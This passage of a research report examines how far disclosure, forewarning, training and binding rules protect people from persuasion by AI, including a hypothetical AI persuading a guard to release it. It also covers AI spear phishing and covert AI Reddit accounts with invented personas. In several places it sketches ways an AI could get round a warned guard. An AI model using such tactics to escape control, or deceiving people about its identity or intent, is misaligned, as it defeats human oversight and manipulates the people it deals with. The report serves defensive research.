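|---|---|---|
| None | 509 | 12.6 |
| AI label | 494 | 13.1 |
| AI label, intent and instructions | 497 | 6.3 |

An ordinary significance test can't show that the AI label was useless. It can only fail to find a difference, which also happens when a study is too small. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr therefore used an equivalence test, which starts by assuming that the effect is large and checks whether the data rule this out. Before collecting data, they decided to treat any effect smaller than 3.7 points in either direction as practically zero. They then tested two claims:

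1. The label lowers the chatbot's effect by at least 3.7 points.
2. The label raises the chatbot's effect by at least 3.7 points.

If the data reject both claims at the 5 percent level, the true effect probably lies between those limits. This is the same as checking whether a 90 percent confidence interval fits inside them. After adjusting for people's starting opinions, the researchers estimated the label's effect at 0.06 points, with a standard error of 1.23:

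0.06 ± 1.645 × 1.23 ≈ −1.97 to 2.08

The interval falls well within the test's limits, so the label passed. The label could still have lowered the chatbot's effect by as much as 2 points, about a sixth of the total, but it couldn't plausibly have halved the effect.

Disclosing intent lowered the chatbot's effect by 6.8 points compared with the AI label alone, with a 95 percent interval from 4.4 to 9.3. The estimated effect was smaller with the intent card on all 60 policies. Only 79 percent of the people who saw the card remembered what it disclosed. For those who did, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr estimate a reduction of about 8.6 points, roughly two thirds of the chatbot's effect.

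About 15.5 percent of the people who saw the intent card also openly disagreed with the chatbot in their messages, compared with 7.1 percent of the control group. Those who saw the card rated the conversation as more manipulative but weren't significantly angrier. They wrote slightly more messages than the control group, so their protection didn't come from cutting the conversation short.

The AI label's failure is easy to overinterpret, because the label gave people almost no new information. In every group, 98 to 99 percent of people knew that they had talked to a chatbot, and nearly a third of the control group remembered seeing an AI label that wasn't there. The experiment shows clearly that an AI can persuade people who know what it is, but not how much more persuasive it would have been if they had thought it was human, because hardly anyone did.

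The experiment also doesn't show which part of the intent card protected people, because they learned the chatbot's goal, its method and its orders to conceal the goal all at once. Reading about the concealment may have made them more wary than reading about the goal did. If so, a guard who knows only that her AI wants to get out might be less protected than these people were.

The chatbot also wasn't told which notice each person had seen, so it kept hiding its goal even from people who had just read its instructions, which wouldn't have made it more convincing. A more capable AI would probably detect a person's suspicion. It might then disclose its goal and the reasons for it, or concede a few points to seem fair. The experiment didn't test whether these tactics would recover the lost 6.8 points or make people even more suspicious.

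Telling people that a chatbot is politically biased may work similarly to telling them its goal. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, people in the group with the strongest treatment were about 0.3 standard deviations less likely to say that the AI had been persuasive. They were also less willing to let an AI challenge their opinions again. A warning can therefore make people benefit less from talking to an honest AI.

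### What Article 50 requires

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr finished collecting data two days before Article 50 of the EU AI Act took effect. The article requires chatbots to disclose that they are AI but doesn't prescribe a design for the disclosure. The researchers prominently displayed the European Commission's badge for AI-generated content, so they doubt that people missed it.

Their results suggest that such a label does little for someone who has knowingly opened a chatbot. It might still help an employee who doesn't know that a colleague is an AI, provided that whoever runs the AI obeys the law. Labels might also help on social media, where people often don't know who or what made the posts. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr didn't test either case.

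The researchers suggest adding a duty to disclose intent, modelled on the EU's separate regulation on political advertising. That regulation requires advertisements to name their sponsors and, if they use personal data for targeting, to explain how. It doesn't cover chatbots. The researchers also want disclosures of intent to be binding and open to audit.

Disclosing intent also has drawbacks for honest persuaders. People who saw the intent card thought the campaign's methods less acceptable and supported stronger penalties against it. A health authority that disclosed its intent when using a chatbot to correct false beliefs about vaccines might persuade fewer people and lose some goodwill. People might also start to ignore such notices after seeing hundreds of them.

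### A warning that did little for shoppers

Disclosing intent doesn't always halve an AI's effect. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) asked 2,012 regular e-book readers to choose a book they expected to receive. Most chose with the help of one of five leading AI models. The researchers had secretly picked a fifth of the books at random as "sponsored".

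When the AI merely listed sponsored books first, 26.8 percent of people chose one. When it was instructed to promote them, 61.2 percent did. In another group, the researchers warned people that the AI would promote some books and labeled each of those books "Sponsored", and 55.5 percent still chose one.

The warned group made 5.7 percentage points fewer sponsored choices than the unwarned group, a difference that was not statistically significant. The standard errors imply a rough 95 percent interval from 12.5 points fewer sponsored choices to 1 point more. Promotion had added about 34 points, so the warning may have removed a third of its effect or none of it, but probably not half. The comparison is less reliable than Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's because the two groups took part in separate studies about three weeks apart.

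Shoppers may have had less reason to resist than people defending a political opinion, because they wanted a recommendation and a sponsored book could suit them as well as any other. The label identified the sponsored book but didn't show how the AI was steering their choice. Among the AI's methods, adding doubts and caveats to its descriptions of the other books best predicted success, and a shopper who saw the label could still miss that those descriptions were unfair.

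Some of the models also adapted to the disclosure, which Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's chatbot couldn't do. They occasionally made it part of their sales pitch by presenting sponsorship as a sign that a book was good or relevant. Salvi and colleagues didn't test whether this helped persuade people.

The researchers told another group of models to hide that they were promoting anything. These models were less persuasive, with 40.7 percent of people choosing a sponsored book. They had toned down their praise, tailored it less to the reader and described the other books more fairly. People were also less likely to identify the promoted books. On a scale where people scored zero if they noticed no bias and 100 percent if they named only sponsored books, the average was 9.5 percent when the AI hid its intent, 17.9 percent when it promoted books freely, and 35.1 percent when people saw the warning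 and labels.

An AI may therefore have to choose between persuading strongly and going unnoticed. But everyone in these groups knew they were talking to an AI, so the result applies to an AI that hides its intent, not to one that hides that it is an AI. An AI that passed for a trusted friend might gain more influence from that trust than it lost by being subtle.

After the experiment, the researchers revealed which books had sponsors and let people swap their book for $1. The share who kept their book fell by about 5 percentage points in each of the three groups the AI had tried to persuade. Knowing about the sponsorship from the start made no difference to how many people changed their minds. Most of those who had wanted to keep their book still did, though the decision was worth only a few dollars.

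### How a smaller shift could affect a rare act

If an organisation needs every one of its guards to refuse an AI, halving the AI's average persuasive effect could prevent far more than half of the failures. An example with invented numbers shows how.

Suppose that 200 employees could each break a rule and release an AI. Each has some willingness to do so on a 0 to 100 scale, and they act only if it rises above 50. Their willingness follows a bell curve with a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 10. Before anyone tries to persuade them, the threshold is four standard deviations above the mean:

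(50 − 10) / 10 = 4

About 0.003 percent of people are that far out on a bell curve. If a conversation raises everyone's willingness by 13 points, roughly the shift without an intent card, the threshold is only 2.7 standard deviations away, and about 0.35 percent of people will act. If the shift is 6.3 points, as with the card, the distance is 3.37 standard deviations, and about 0.04 percent will act. If the employees decide independently, the chance that at least one of them releases the AI is:

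1 − (1 − share who act)²⁰⁰

| Persuasion | Average willingness | Share who act | Chance that at least one of 200 acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 0.003% | 0.6% |
| 13-point shift | 23 | 0.35% | 50% |
| 6.3-point shift | 16.3 | 0.04% | 7% |

The warning halves the shift but cuts the share of people who act by about 90%, because a bell curve thins out very quickly far from its centre.

No study shows that shifts in opinion carry over to resolutions in this way. People who have promised to refuse may not become slightly more willing with each good argument. In the petition experiments, how far the AI moved people's attitudes was almost no help in predicting how many would sign.

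The example also assumes that persuasion moves everyone by the same amount, which is unrealistic. In Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's data, people who started with the same opinion still ended up far apart, with a standard deviation of about 19 points, though some of that is noise in the ratings. Suppose that the shifts in the example vary from person to person with a standard deviation of 10, independently of how willing each person was to begin with. The standard deviation of willingness after the conversation is then about 14:

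√(10² + 10²) ≈ 14.1

With an average shift of 6.3 points, about 0.9 percent of people would act, and the chance that at least one of the 200 would act is about 82 percent. That is higher than the 50 percent in the table for people who had no warning and all moved by 13 points. A warning that lowered the average shift but left a few people very persuadable might therefore do little to protect the organisation.

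Experiments of the usual size couldn't detect this difference. Given the shares in the table, researchers with 500 people in each group would expect about two people in the unwarned group to act and probably none in the warned group, which could easily be chance. To measure the difference reliably, they would need several thousand people in each group, and each person would need a real rule to break.

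## Forewarning, inoculation and prior commitment in human psychology

Telling people a chatbot's goal roughly halved its effect on their opinions, but the experiment couldn't show how the warning worked. Psychologists have tested such warnings since at least 1961, mostly on students who were about to hear or read a short message from a human. Their results give some idea of what a warning does, and so of how a more capable AI might get around it.

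### How a warning could work

In 1994, the marketing researchers Marian Friestad and Peter Wright proposed the persuasion knowledge model. They argued that people learn about persuasion throughout their lives, and that a tactic works differently on them once they recognise it. A customer who knows that salesmen flatter people hears a compliment as part of the sales pitch. A person guarding an AI benefits from this knowledge only if she already knows the tactic and has enough attention to spare to notice it. A highly capable AI could use tactics that nobody has described, or distract her with a hard problem while it used familiar ones. It could also win her trust by being useful, which she might not recognise as a tactic.

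The psychologist Jack Brehm argued in 1966 that people push back when they feel someone is threatening their freedom to choose, a reaction he called reactance. The guard needs hardly any time and no knowledge of the subject to react this way, because she only has to feel pushed. An AI could avoid provoking her by often reminding her that the decision is hers. It might even turn her resentment against her employer by pointing out that he doesn't trust her to judge for herself.

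A warned person can also prepare counterarguments by going over her own reasons and looking for faults in the other side's. This takes motivation, some knowledge of the subject, and time. A persuader can leave her less time by going faster. According to a Lumen Learning psychology textbook, fast talkers are more persuasive partly because listeners can't come up with objections while they listen. The guard is reading, so she can stop and think, but the AI can answer each objection at once and raise points she didn't prepare for. The AI can't easily stop her from preparing before the conversation starts.

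### Forewarning experiments

Wood and Quinn (2003), in *Forewarned and Forearmed?*, pooled the results of several decades of experiments. In a typical one, researchers told some people that they were about to receive a message opposing their views, delivered it within 15 minutes, and then asked for their opinions. Other people received the same message without a warning. The studies used different scales, so Wood and Quinn expressed each difference in standard deviations:

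d = (average opinion of warned people − average opinion of unwarned people) / standard deviation of opinions

Higher scores mean opinions closer to the message, so a negative *d* means the warning made people more resistant. If scores have a standard deviation of 25 points on a 0 to 100 scale, a *d* of −0.38 means the warned group ended up 9.5 points further from the message.

| Warned people | Number of studies | Effect of the warning (d) |
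|---|---|---|
| All, in the main comparison | 17 | −0.38 |
| Topic with immediate consequences for them | 6 | −0.92 |
| Topic with few or distant consequences | 6 | −0.01 |
| Wrote down their thoughts before the message | 3 | −0.64 |
| Did an unrelated task before the message | 3 | 0.20 |

In the main comparison, 16 of the 17 studies found some resistance. Among people who did an unrelated task, the figure was positive but not distinguishable from zero, so distraction seems to have removed the warning's benefit. People resisted more when they had a reason to think and when researchers asked them to write down their thoughts. These results suggest that warnings work mainly by prompting people to prepare counterarguments. On topics that mattered to them, a delay of 2 to 10 minutes between the warning and the message also increased resistance.

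Reactance explains the results less well. If people mainly resented an attempt to change their minds, warnings that mentioned the attempt should have worked best. But warnings that mentioned only the intent to persuade had about the same effect (−0.45) as those that gave only the topic and the position (−0.42). Wood and Quinn don't rule reactance out, because few of the studies measured what the warnings made people feel.

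The figure of −0.92 may be a poor guide to how the guard would respond, even though few topics could matter more to her than whether to release a dangerous machine. It comes from six small experiments, with between 10 and 22 people in each group and results ranging from −0.17 to −2.70. In four of them, researchers told students about a planned university policy, such as compulsory final exams, and varied how soon it would take effect. A student who dislikes exams already has plenty of arguments against them, but the guard may know much less about the reasons an AI could give for its release.

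Warned people still seem to have moved a little towards the message. In seven studies, they ended up 0.21 standard deviations closer to it than people who got neither the warning nor the message. This is less certain than the main result, because the interval runs from −0.15 to 0.61 when the calculation allows for real differences between studies.

A warning can also make people give in before they hear the message. In 20 studies that measured opinions after the warning but before the message, warned people had moved 0.37 standard deviations towards the position they were about to hear. They moved 0.71 when they expected an expert, but didn't move when they expected someone like themselves. They moved furthest, by 0.88, when researchers told them that earlier audiences had found the message convincing. Wood and Quinn think that people who expect to lose an argument agree in advance so that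 they won't feel gullible later. These shifts largely disappeared if the researchers cancelled the message.

An employer who warns guards that an AI can persuade almost anyone may therefore weaken some guards' resistance before they read any of its messages. This risk is probably smaller when guards care about the decision, because warned people moved away from the position they expected to hear on topics with immediate consequences. Even so, a warning that tells guards to think through their reasons for refusing is likely to help more than one that emphasizes how persuasive the AI is.

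### Practice against weakened arguments

In the early 1960s, the psychologist William McGuire tried to help people resist persuasion by showing them a weak version of an argument against something they believed, usually with a rebuttal, before they met the full version. Psychologists call this inoculation, by analogy with vaccination. Across later experiments, it made people about 0.4 standard deviations more resistant than no preparation did, which is similar to the effect of a warning in Wood and Quinn's main comparison.

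In experiments, people who have practised against one set of arguments resist new arguments about as well as the ones they practised on. This is encouraging for the guard, who can't rehearse everything an AI might say. But the researchers chose the new arguments to make the test fair, whereas a capable AI could search for the argument her training prepared her for least.

The protection seems to last through short and moderate delays and then fade after about two weeks. *Long-Term Effectiveness of Inoculation Against Misinformation* (2021) describes experiments in which people rated how reliable fake news was. When researchers tested them at regular intervals, the benefit lasted for at least three months. Without regular testing, it had faded after two months and was no longer statistically significant. The tests may have acted as practice, since a further experiment found that people weren't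 simply remembering the test items.

Refresher sessions might therefore keep guards prepared, but the evidence for them is mixed. Faunalytics' *Memory Boosters Help Misinformation Inoculation Last Longer* summarises studies of three kinds of training. After video training, a memory refresher preserved the whole effect for 30 days. After text or game training, its advantage was not statistically significant. How well people remembered the training was the best predictor of whether it still protected them.

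The protection may weaken more with time than with repeated attacks. In an experiment with 230 people, it weakened over intervals of two, four and six weeks but survived three persuasive messages. However, a year of daily conversations with an AI would involve far more than three messages, and the messages in the experiment could not be adapted to people's replies.

### When a disclosure adds pressure

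Learning that an adviser has something to gain can make people more likely to follow bad advice. Sah, Loewenstein and Cain (2013), in *The Burden of Disclosure*, recruited 240 members of the public in Pittsburgh and paired them as advisers and choosers. Each chooser picked one of two dice rolls for small prizes. Roll A offered clearly better prizes, and 98 percent of people in an earlier test had preferred it.

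Some advisers would get a dice roll of their own only if the chooser picked B. The researchers made one group of these advisers disclose this in writing and told the others not to mention it. Choosers saw the full list of prizes and made their choice while the adviser watched.

When the adviser had nothing to gain from the choice, 93 percent of choosers picked A. When the adviser had an interest in B, 42 percent picked B if that interest was hidden and 76 percent did if the adviser disclosed it. The experiment was fairly small, with 93 pairs in the hidden and disclosed groups, so the increase with disclosure could plausibly be from about 15 to 52 percentage points. Among choosers whose adviser had recommended B, those who read the disclosure trusted the advice less but felt more pressure to follow it.

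Sah and colleagues call this the panhandler effect, after the discomfort of refusing a beggar face to face. "I get a prize if you choose B" is meant as a warning, but it can sound like "please choose B". Both people know about the request and will see whether the chooser grants it.

People may also worry that refusing advice will give offence. *Insinuation Anxiety* (Sah, Loewenstein and Cain, 2018) found in four experiments that people feared an adviser would take a refusal as a sign of distrust. For example, a patient can turn down a drug trial out of caution, but once her doctor has disclosed a conflict of interest, her refusal may seem to accuse the doctor of corruption. The Los Angeles Times reported an experiment in which a man advised passengers to choose a lottery. With no advice, 8 percent chose it. With his advice, 20 percent did, and when he added that he would receive a bonus if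 they did, 42 percent did, although they said they trusted him less.

The guard could feel both kinds of pressure. She knows the AI wants to get out, and if she believes it can suffer, she may take that as a plea for help. If it has been honest with her for a year, refusing to believe it may feel like calling it a liar. But the choosers in Pittsburgh gave up only a chance of a better voucher, and most people would probably risk seeming rude to prevent a disaster. The choosers were also facing a person, whereas someone who regards a chatbot as a tool has no reason to spare its feelings.

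In further experiments, Sah and colleagues found that people felt less pressure if someone other than the adviser told them about the conflict, or if the adviser didn't know that they knew. Being able to decide in private or change their minds later also helped. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's card met the first two conditions, because it came from outside the chat and the chatbot had no information about who had seen it. An AI that announced its own aim and then waited for the guard's answer might lose less of its influence than their chatbot did.

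Disclosure can affect the adviser too. In earlier experiments by Cain, Loewenstein and Don Moore, advisers who had disclosed a conflict of interest gave more biased advice, perhaps because they felt they had given fair warning. A company that discloses its chatbot's aim could similarly feel free to make the chatbot pushier.

### Promises, plans and binding rules

The guard also decided what to do before the conversation began, which protects her in a way that a warning alone can't. In the classic 1955 experiment on such commitments, Morton Deutsch and Harold Gerard asked people to judge the lengths of lines after hearing others give wrong answers. People who wrote down their own answer before hearing the others went along with them less often. Writing it on a pad and immediately wiping it clean helped less than writing it on paper. But these people were defending something they had seen,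 whereas the guard has to defend a decision against arguments she hasn't heard yet.

A resolution also works better if it specifies what to do and when. In 2006, Peter Gollwitzer and Paschal Sheeran pooled 94 tests of plans in the form "if this happens, I will do that" and found that such plans raised people's achievement of their goals by 0.65 standard deviations. The guard could plan to end the conversation and phone her supervisor as soon as she feels inclined to release the AI. She could follow this plan without winning the argument. However, most people in those tests were trying to do things like exercise more, and had no skilled opponent trying to talk them out of it.

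Putting money at stake helps some people keep a resolution. Xavier Giné, Dean Karlan and Jonathan Zinman offered smokers in the Philippines a savings account whose balance they would lose if they failed a nicotine test six months later. The offer raised the share who passed by about 3 percentage points. Only about a tenth of the smokers accepted it, and those who did could still smoke if they were willing to lose the money.

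A rule can instead take the decision away from the person being persuaded. If a safe has a time lock, a bank clerk can't open it early, even if a robber terrifies her into wanting to. Similarly, an employer could design the AI's controls so that the guard can't release it alone. The AI would then achieve little by persuading the guard, however persuasive it was.

The gatekeepers in the AI-box games had no such rule. They could reopen the question with every message, and one moment of doubt was enough to lose. Suppose that a guard has a 1 percent chance of giving in each time she reconsiders, independently of the other times. If she reconsiders 100 times, the chance that she gives in at least once is about 63 percent:

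1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63

A real guard's chances of giving in wouldn't be independent, since someone who has refused 50 times is probably hard to persuade. But the example shows why a resolution she reconsiders all day is weaker than one she reviews once a week with a colleague.

A delay would help for the same reason. If a release took effect only after the guard confirmed it the next day, out of the AI's sight, she could decide in private and change her mind. Both conditions reduced the pressure in Sah and colleagues' experiments. SoundLogic, who released Tuxedage's AI and regretted it after some thought, might have cancelled the release if the game had allowed it.

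Commitments can also help the persuader. The AI might first ask the guard whether she would release a system that experts had shown to be safe. If she says yes, she may find it harder to refuse when it produces something that looks like proof. Binding rules also apply when the AI is telling the truth about the dam, so someone has to be able to change them in an emergency. The AI would do better to try to persuade that person than the guard.

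### Training people to resist AI

*Train Yourself as an LLM* (Fan, Ge and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people resist AI persuasion better once they understand how language models work. The study used a tutorial of about 15 minutes in which players act as a model in training. They predict the next word, imitate sample answers, and choose the reply that a scoring system prefers. The tutorial also shows how models persuade with emotional appeals and personal details, and has players write persuasive messages themselves.

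In December 2025, the researchers randomly assigned people to this tutorial or to a video about the history of AI. Each person then talked to one of three chatbots based on GPT-4o. One asked for donations to Save the Children, another tried to get money by any means for no particular cause, and the third recommended hotels, favouring certain ones. The analysis covered 274 people.

The tutorial reduced the odds of being persuaded by 42 percent. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so this is not the same as 42 percent fewer people. Among those who had watched the video, 32.4 percent agreed to pay the chatbot that had no cause. If the average reduction applied to them, the tutorial would have lowered that share to about 22 percent:

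odds without the tutorial = 0.324 / 0.676 ≈ 0.48

odds with the tutorial = 0.58 × 0.48 ≈ 0.28

share persuaded = 0.28 / 1.28 ≈ 22 percent

The result was barely statistically significant (p = 0.045), and repeating the calculation with the ends of the 95 percent interval gives a range of 14 to 32 percent. People also knew the payments were imaginary. Fan and colleagues didn't retest anyone, so the protection may fade over time, as inoculation does.

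It is also unclear why the tutorial worked. People who took it rated their knowledge of AI more highly, but that knowledge didn't predict whether a chatbot persuaded them. Their trust in AI fell no further than that of people who watched the video. The examples of manipulation may have mattered more than the lessons on how models work, and a version without those examples could test this.

Trained people were also less likely to give to the charity, so some of the protection meant less support for a good cause. General wariness does little harm to a guard who has one request to refuse, but it could lead a politician who depends on an AI adviser to ignore good advice. She would need to learn which advice to doubt.

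### Stronger persuaders

Nearly all the older studies used human persuaders of ordinary skill, and most used a fixed message. A student who thought of a good objection to compulsory exams could keep it, because the speech couldn't respond to her. In a conversation, an AI can ask for her objection and answer it. If warnings protect people mainly by leading them to prepare counterarguments, they could offer much less protection against an AI, especially one that knows the subject better than she does.

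There is some evidence that warnings still help against better persuaders. Judging by Wood and Quinn's averages, unwarned people moved about 0.59 standard deviations (0.21 plus 0.38) and warned people 0.21, so the warning removed roughly two thirds of the effect. This figure is rough because the two averages come from different sets of studies. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's card removed about half of the effect of a 2026 chatbot that could answer objections and had far more facts available than most speakers in the older studies. But the warnings, topics, people and methods differed too much for the comparison to show a trend.

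Researchers could test whether a warning becomes less effective as models become more persuasive by giving people the same warning before they talk to models of increasing persuasive ability. If the warning halved every model's effect, better models would still move people further, but the warning would remain worth giving. If it removed half of an old model's effect but only a tenth of a new one's, employers would have good reason to rely on delays and second signatures instead.

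## Social engineering by humans and by AI

A fraudster who wants a password usually writes to somebody who has one. Employers have warned their staff about this for years, and many large organisations train them to notice and refuse such requests. Records of social engineering show how people behave when their job or their employer's money is at risk, which an experiment with a £1 bonus can't show. The people in these records also differed widely in how much they knew about who was persuading them, from a finance worker who thought the orders came from the boss to a prison employee who knew that she was helping two murderers.

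### Emails from a false sender

The sender of a phishing email poses as someone the reader has reason to trust, and tries to get the reader to click a link or hand over a password. Spear phishing adds details about the reader to make the email more believable. Collecting those details by hand takes time, so spear phishing used to make sense mainly for valuable targets.

A language model can research each target and write them a personalized phishing email. Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*, built a tool that looked people up online, wrote each of them an email and sent it. They tested it on 101 people, recruited mainly around universities and randomly divided into four groups. An ordinary scam email got 12 percent of people to click. Emails by human experts and emails by the AI each got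 54 percent, and AI emails written with human help got 56 percent.

The equal scores don't show that the AI wrote as well as the experts. With about 25 people in each group, a score of 54 percent is compatible with a true rate from about 35 to 71 percent. The experts also wrote a single email for their whole group, offering a research collaboration, while the AI used its research on each person, which was accurate and useful in 88 percent of cases. The comparison is still realistic for fraud, though, because researching thousands of strangers by hand is impractical. Heiding and colleagues estimate that AI could make phishing up to 50 times more profitable when the audience is large.

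Participants' expectations may have raised all the click rates. The researchers had told them to expect targeted marketing emails and had not mentioned phishing or click tracking, so they had less reason than usual to find a stranger's link odd.

*Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?* (2025) describes a later test that got far fewer clicks. The researchers sent one to three AI-written phishing messages to each of 108 older volunteers in California who had agreed to take part in a study about emails. Reuters, which worked with the researchers, reported that about 11 percent clicked.

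Click rates depend heavily on the story in the email, so the gap between 11 and 54 percent doesn't mean that older people are harder to fool. *Breaking Bad Email Habits* (2026) summarises an experiment in which Goel, Williams and Dincelli sent imitation phishing emails to 7,225 undergraduates. On average 13.3 percent clicked, but 37.3 percent did when the email threatened their course registration. An AI that picks the right story for each reader may therefore get more clicks than one that only writes better sentences.

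Phishing emails also arouse less suspicion when the sender seems credible. In *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026), people found AI-written emails less suspicious than real phishing emails from an industry archive, though different people read each set. Among the 35 AI emails, those with more credible senders aroused less suspicion (a correlation of −0.44), as did the more personal ones (−0.49). The emails that aroused the most suspicion mostly used stories in which the sender would naturally be a stranger.

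These are only ratings, and *Engineered Persuasion* (2026), another study of how people judge AI-written emails, stresses that researchers should distinguish such ratings from behaviour in the field. None of these studies sent the same email under both a false name and an honest one, so they can't show how much of the AI's success came from the false name.

A disguise can also fail. In August 2026, AISI reported that an AI agent using false identities had pressed a software maintainer, who refused.

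### A video call with people who weren't there

In early 2024, a finance worker in the Hong Kong office of Arup, a British engineering firm, received a message, apparently from the company's chief financial officer, about a secret transaction. The worker suspected phishing, but then joined a video call with fake versions of the finance chief and several colleagues, who all looked and sounded right. Afterwards the worker made 15 transfers worth HK$200 million, or about $25 million, and discovered the fraud only after checking with head office.

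The worker had good reason to be suspicious, but the fraudsters overcame that suspicion with what looked like better proof of identity and hardly needed to argue. Hong Kong police believed the fraudsters had prepared the video in advance, in which case the fake colleagues could not have answered many objections. A persuader who passes for the boss needs very little skill, because employees are used to doing what the boss asks.

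Later that year, somebody imitating the voice of Ferrari's chief executive phoned one of the company's managers. According to Bloomberg, the manager asked which book the chief executive had recommended to him a few days earlier, and the caller hung up. The question worked because the caller relied entirely on a false identity, so it would be useless against an AI that said openly that it was an AI.

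These two cases, like the published AI-box games, don't show how often such attempts succeed. Companies and police find out when money goes missing, but they rarely hear about the calls that staff hung up on. A phishing trial gives a much better estimate of the success rate, because the researchers know how many emails they sent. But no trial could put $25 million at stake, so only the fraud reports show how much a deceived employee may hand over.

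### Undisclosed AI accounts on Reddit

Fraudsters hide both who they are and what they want. Researchers at the University of Zurich tested a less usual case, in which people knew that the writer wanted to change their minds but not that the writer was an AI. The experiment took place on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. Posters award a "delta" to comments that change their view.

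*Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), an anonymous draft, describes the team's results. Between November 2024 and March 2025, the team's accounts commented on 1,061 posts. For each post, language models drafted 16 replies, another model picked the best in a knockout tournament, and an account posted it after a delay of about 15 minutes. More than half of the posts later disappeared, so the team analysed only the other 478.

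| Who wrote the comments | Share that earned a delta | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|
| AI that saw only the post | 17% | 12–23% |
| AI that also had guesses about the poster's age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics | 18% | 13–25% |
| AI trained on comments that had earned deltas | 9% | 5–14% |
| Human users | 3% | 2–3% |

The table probably overstates the AI's advantage by showing it as about six times as persuasive as people. The team randomly assigned posts among the three kinds of AI, but not between AI and humans. The human figure also covers every direct reply to a post, including hasty ones, whereas each AI comment was chosen over 15 others. Comparing the AI with individual users is fairer. Among experienced users who had already earned at least 30 deltas, about 2 percent had a higher success rate than the best version of the AI. The AI was therefore extremely persuasive,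 but not clearly better than the best humans.

Guesses about the poster made almost no difference, much as in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments. The rise from 17 to 18 percent is so small that it could easily be chance, though the neuroscientist David Eagleman treats it as a real improvement that could swing elections.

Eagleman also argues that the AI accounts "simply made better arguments" and tricked nobody, but this leaves out the personal histories that some of them invented. According to Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025), one account posed as a rape victim, another as a counsellor who worked with abuse victims, and a third as a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. Readers reasonably treat personal experience as evidence, and an AI that disclosed what it was could not have offered this evidence. None of the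 accounts disclosed that it was an AI, and the draft doesn't compare comments that used an invented history with comments that didn't. Eagleman could be right about most of the comments, but the experiment can't show it.

The draft reports that no user ever raised the concern that an AI had written the comments. But Reddit says it detected many of the accounts, and it removed 21 of the 34, according to Pursuit's *We can't tell if we're being persuaded by a person*, though the order of events is somewhat unclear. A platform can look at an account's behavior across hundreds of posts, while a reader usually sees one comment.

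The team asked nobody for consent and broke the forum's rule against AI comments. 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment* reports that the university's ethics committee had advised the researchers to inform participants as much as possible and to follow the platform's rules, but the committee's advice was not binding. The team also used a model to profile users and falsely told it that the users had consented.

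The forum's moderators made the experiment public in April 2025. The university formally warned the lead investigator, and Reddit's chief lawyer announced legal demands. According to Research Live's *Researchers used Reddit to conduct undisclosed AI-based study*, the researchers apologised, said they would not publish the results, and permanently stopped using the data. The figures therefore come from an unreviewed draft that nobody is likely to check.

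One commenter on Retraction Watch's article wrote that if AI accounts became common, they would stop letting anything they read online change their mind. If many people reacted this way, covert persuasion would gradually destroy the trust it depends on, and honest human writers would lose that trust too.

### Employees who know that phishing exists

Companies hope that training will make employees suspicious, as the Arup worker was at first. Ho, Mirian and colleagues analysed a trial of such training at UC San Diego Health, a US hospital system, in *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (2025). The hospital system sent imitation phishing emails to 19,789 employees in eight monthly rounds in 2023. The employees knew that their employer ran such tests, but not when.

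The hospital randomly divided employees into five groups of about 3,950. In four groups, anyone who clicked on the link saw a page of advice about phishing, with a different version for each group. In the fifth, people who clicked saw only an error message. The average click rate in the four training groups was 1.7 percentage points lower than in the fifth.

That difference is unlikely to be due to chance, but it is very small. The untrained group clicked on a typical email about 13.8 percent of the time. In a company of 1,000 people, a fraudster would get about 138 clicks without the training and about 121 with it, and he may need only one stolen password.

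Every employee in the trial, including those in the fifth group, had to take a yearly security course, much of it about phishing. The trial therefore measured what extra training adds to a general warning, and it doesn't show that warnings are useless. The course itself doesn't seem to have helped for long, if at all. People who had taken it within the past month clicked about as often as those who hadn't taken it for over a year.

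Most employees in the training groups also got little or no extra training. They saw the advice only if they clicked, and fewer than one in ten did in the first month. More than half of the visits to the advice page ended within ten seconds. People who finished an interactive version of the training were 19 percent less likely to click later than people who saw it but didn't finish. However, they may have been more careful to begin with. The 1.7 points are therefore the benefit of running this kind of programme. The training might do more if hospitals could get staff to read it.

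Ho and colleagues describe another large trial, in which Lain and colleagues studied 14,000 employees of a different organisation for 15 months. Employees who received training clicked more often than those who didn't. In a smaller follow-up, training helped a little, but no more than emails that only warned people of the consequences of failing again. The training may have helped only by reminding people that phishing exists.

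By the end of the hospital trial, 56 percent of employees had clicked at least once. One possible explanation is that most organisations contain a large group of careless people, but the numbers don't fit that well. Employees clicked on about 12.7 percent of the emails they received, and they received about 7.5 each. If everyone had been equally likely to click each time, independently of what they had done before, the share who clicked at least once would have been:

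1 − (1 − 0.127)^7.5 ≈ 64 percent

The actual share is a little lower, so some people were more careful than others, but the differences were too small to divide the staff into the gullible and the safe. Hundreds of people avoided the first seven emails and clicked on the eighth. An employer who tested everyone once and retrained those who failed would miss most of the people who would fail later.

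### Why a general warning is easy to forget

The share of people who clicked varied far more among the hospital's ten emails than between the trained groups and the untrained one. The table shows that share for seven of the emails.

| Subject of the email | No training | Four training groups |
|---|---|---|
| Outlook password | 1.6% | 1.5–2.4% |
| Problem with a login | 3.4% | 1.0–1.3% |
| Enrolment for staff benefits | 9.0% | 6.7–7.0% |
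| Building evacuation | 11.7% | 8.3–9.3% |
| Traffic ticket | 20.4% | 16.4–20.1% |
| Dress code | 30.0% | 26.9–27.4% |
| Vacation policy | 31.0% | 29.9–32.0% |

Very few people fell for the emails about passwords and logins, which are the standard example of phishing. Nearly a third clicked on the one about vacation policy, and training made no visible difference to that rate. People probably apply a warning only when something reminds them of it. A vacation notice looks like any other message from HR, so an employee who knows all about phishing may read it without asking whether it is genuine.

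Forewarned people in the psychology experiments resisted mainly because they had time to prepare counterarguments. An employee can't prepare counterarguments to a message she doesn't recognise as an attempt at persuasion. The guard has this problem only when the AI asks for something that seems unrelated to getting out.

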